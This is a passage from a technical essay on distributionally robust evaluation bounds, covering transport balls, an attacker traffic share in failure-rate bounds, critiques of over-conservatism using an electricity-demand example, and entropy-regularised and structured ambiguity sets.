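If the evaluator can limit attackers' share of traffic, for instance by capping requests per account, that share can enter the bound directly. Suppose attackers send 2 per cent of all prompts and always succeed, while ordinary use stays within 0.3 edits of the test data, where the certified failure rate is 12 per cent. The overall failure rate is then at most 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.12, or 13.8 per cent. If the attackers' prompts are 50 edits from ordinary ones, a single transport ball would need a radius of about 1.3 edits to include them. That radius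 would also allow much larger changes to the ordinary prompts, and the bound would be 32 per cent.

### Are the worst cases too pessimistic?

Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, argue that transport balls give too much weight to rare disasters. In their example, an electricity planner expects demand of 1, 1.5, 2 or 4 units, with probabilities of 35, 34, 30 and 1 per cent. Demand above the available capacity is very costly. With a radius of 0.15, the adversary moves a probability of 0.075 from 2 units to 4, which raises the probability of the extreme event from 1 to 8.5 per cent. The planner then adds 1.5 units of capacity instead of 0.5.

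To fix this, Shen and colleagues measure distance by a weighted sum of transport cost and Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises large relative changes in probability. With a weight of 0.97 on the divergence, they report a worst-case probability of 4.79 per cent for the extreme event. But by their formula, their reported distribution is at a combined distance of only 0.04 from the data. At the original radius of 0.15, the new set would contain a distribution that gives the extreme event a probability of 10 per cent. The improvement in this example therefore depends on using a smaller radius with the new distance. Shen and colleagues propose a bootstrap method for matching the confidence levels of the two sets, and a fair comparison needs some matching of this kind. Their set also contains only re-weightings of the observed scenarios, so it can't include a disaster that isn't in the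 data.

Whether 8.5 per cent is too pessimistic depends on what the radius is meant to cover. If the 1 per cent is one event in 100 independent observations, the data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so 8.5 per cent is too high for a radius meant to cover only sampling error. If the climate is changing, past data alone can't rule out 8.5 per cent.

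The worst distribution in a transport ball typically consists of a few isolated points, while real quantities usually vary continuously. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, say that this can make decisions overly conservative or unrealistic. They add an entropy term to the transport cost, which rules out distributions without a density. They also restrict the transport plans so that, given the old context (such as the weather), the new context does not depend on the old outcome (such as demand). Strong duality still holds under their conditions.

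In the dual, the supremum around each data point becomes a soft maximum of the form T log E[exp(g/T)], where the expectation is over random noise around the point. If 1 per cent of the noise causes a failure with loss 1, then with T = 0.5 the soft maximum is about 0.03, while the ordinary supremum is close to 1 when the transport penalty is low enough. The soft maximum is reasonable for weather or demand, which nobody chooses in order to make the model fail, but it would be a mistake for prompts, because a user can type the exact prompt that fails.

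A structured ambiguity set lowers the bound by excluding distributions, and the evaluator has to justify each exclusion. Conformal sets have an advantage because their limit follows from a chosen probability of error, although the evaluator still chooses the score and the weights. For other sets, the witness helps check the assumptions. If it relies on inputs that can't occur, the evaluator can add a constraint that excludes them and solve again. Repeating this until the bound looks acceptable would fit the ambiguity set to the desired answer, so the evidence for each new constraint should not depend on how much it lowers the bound.
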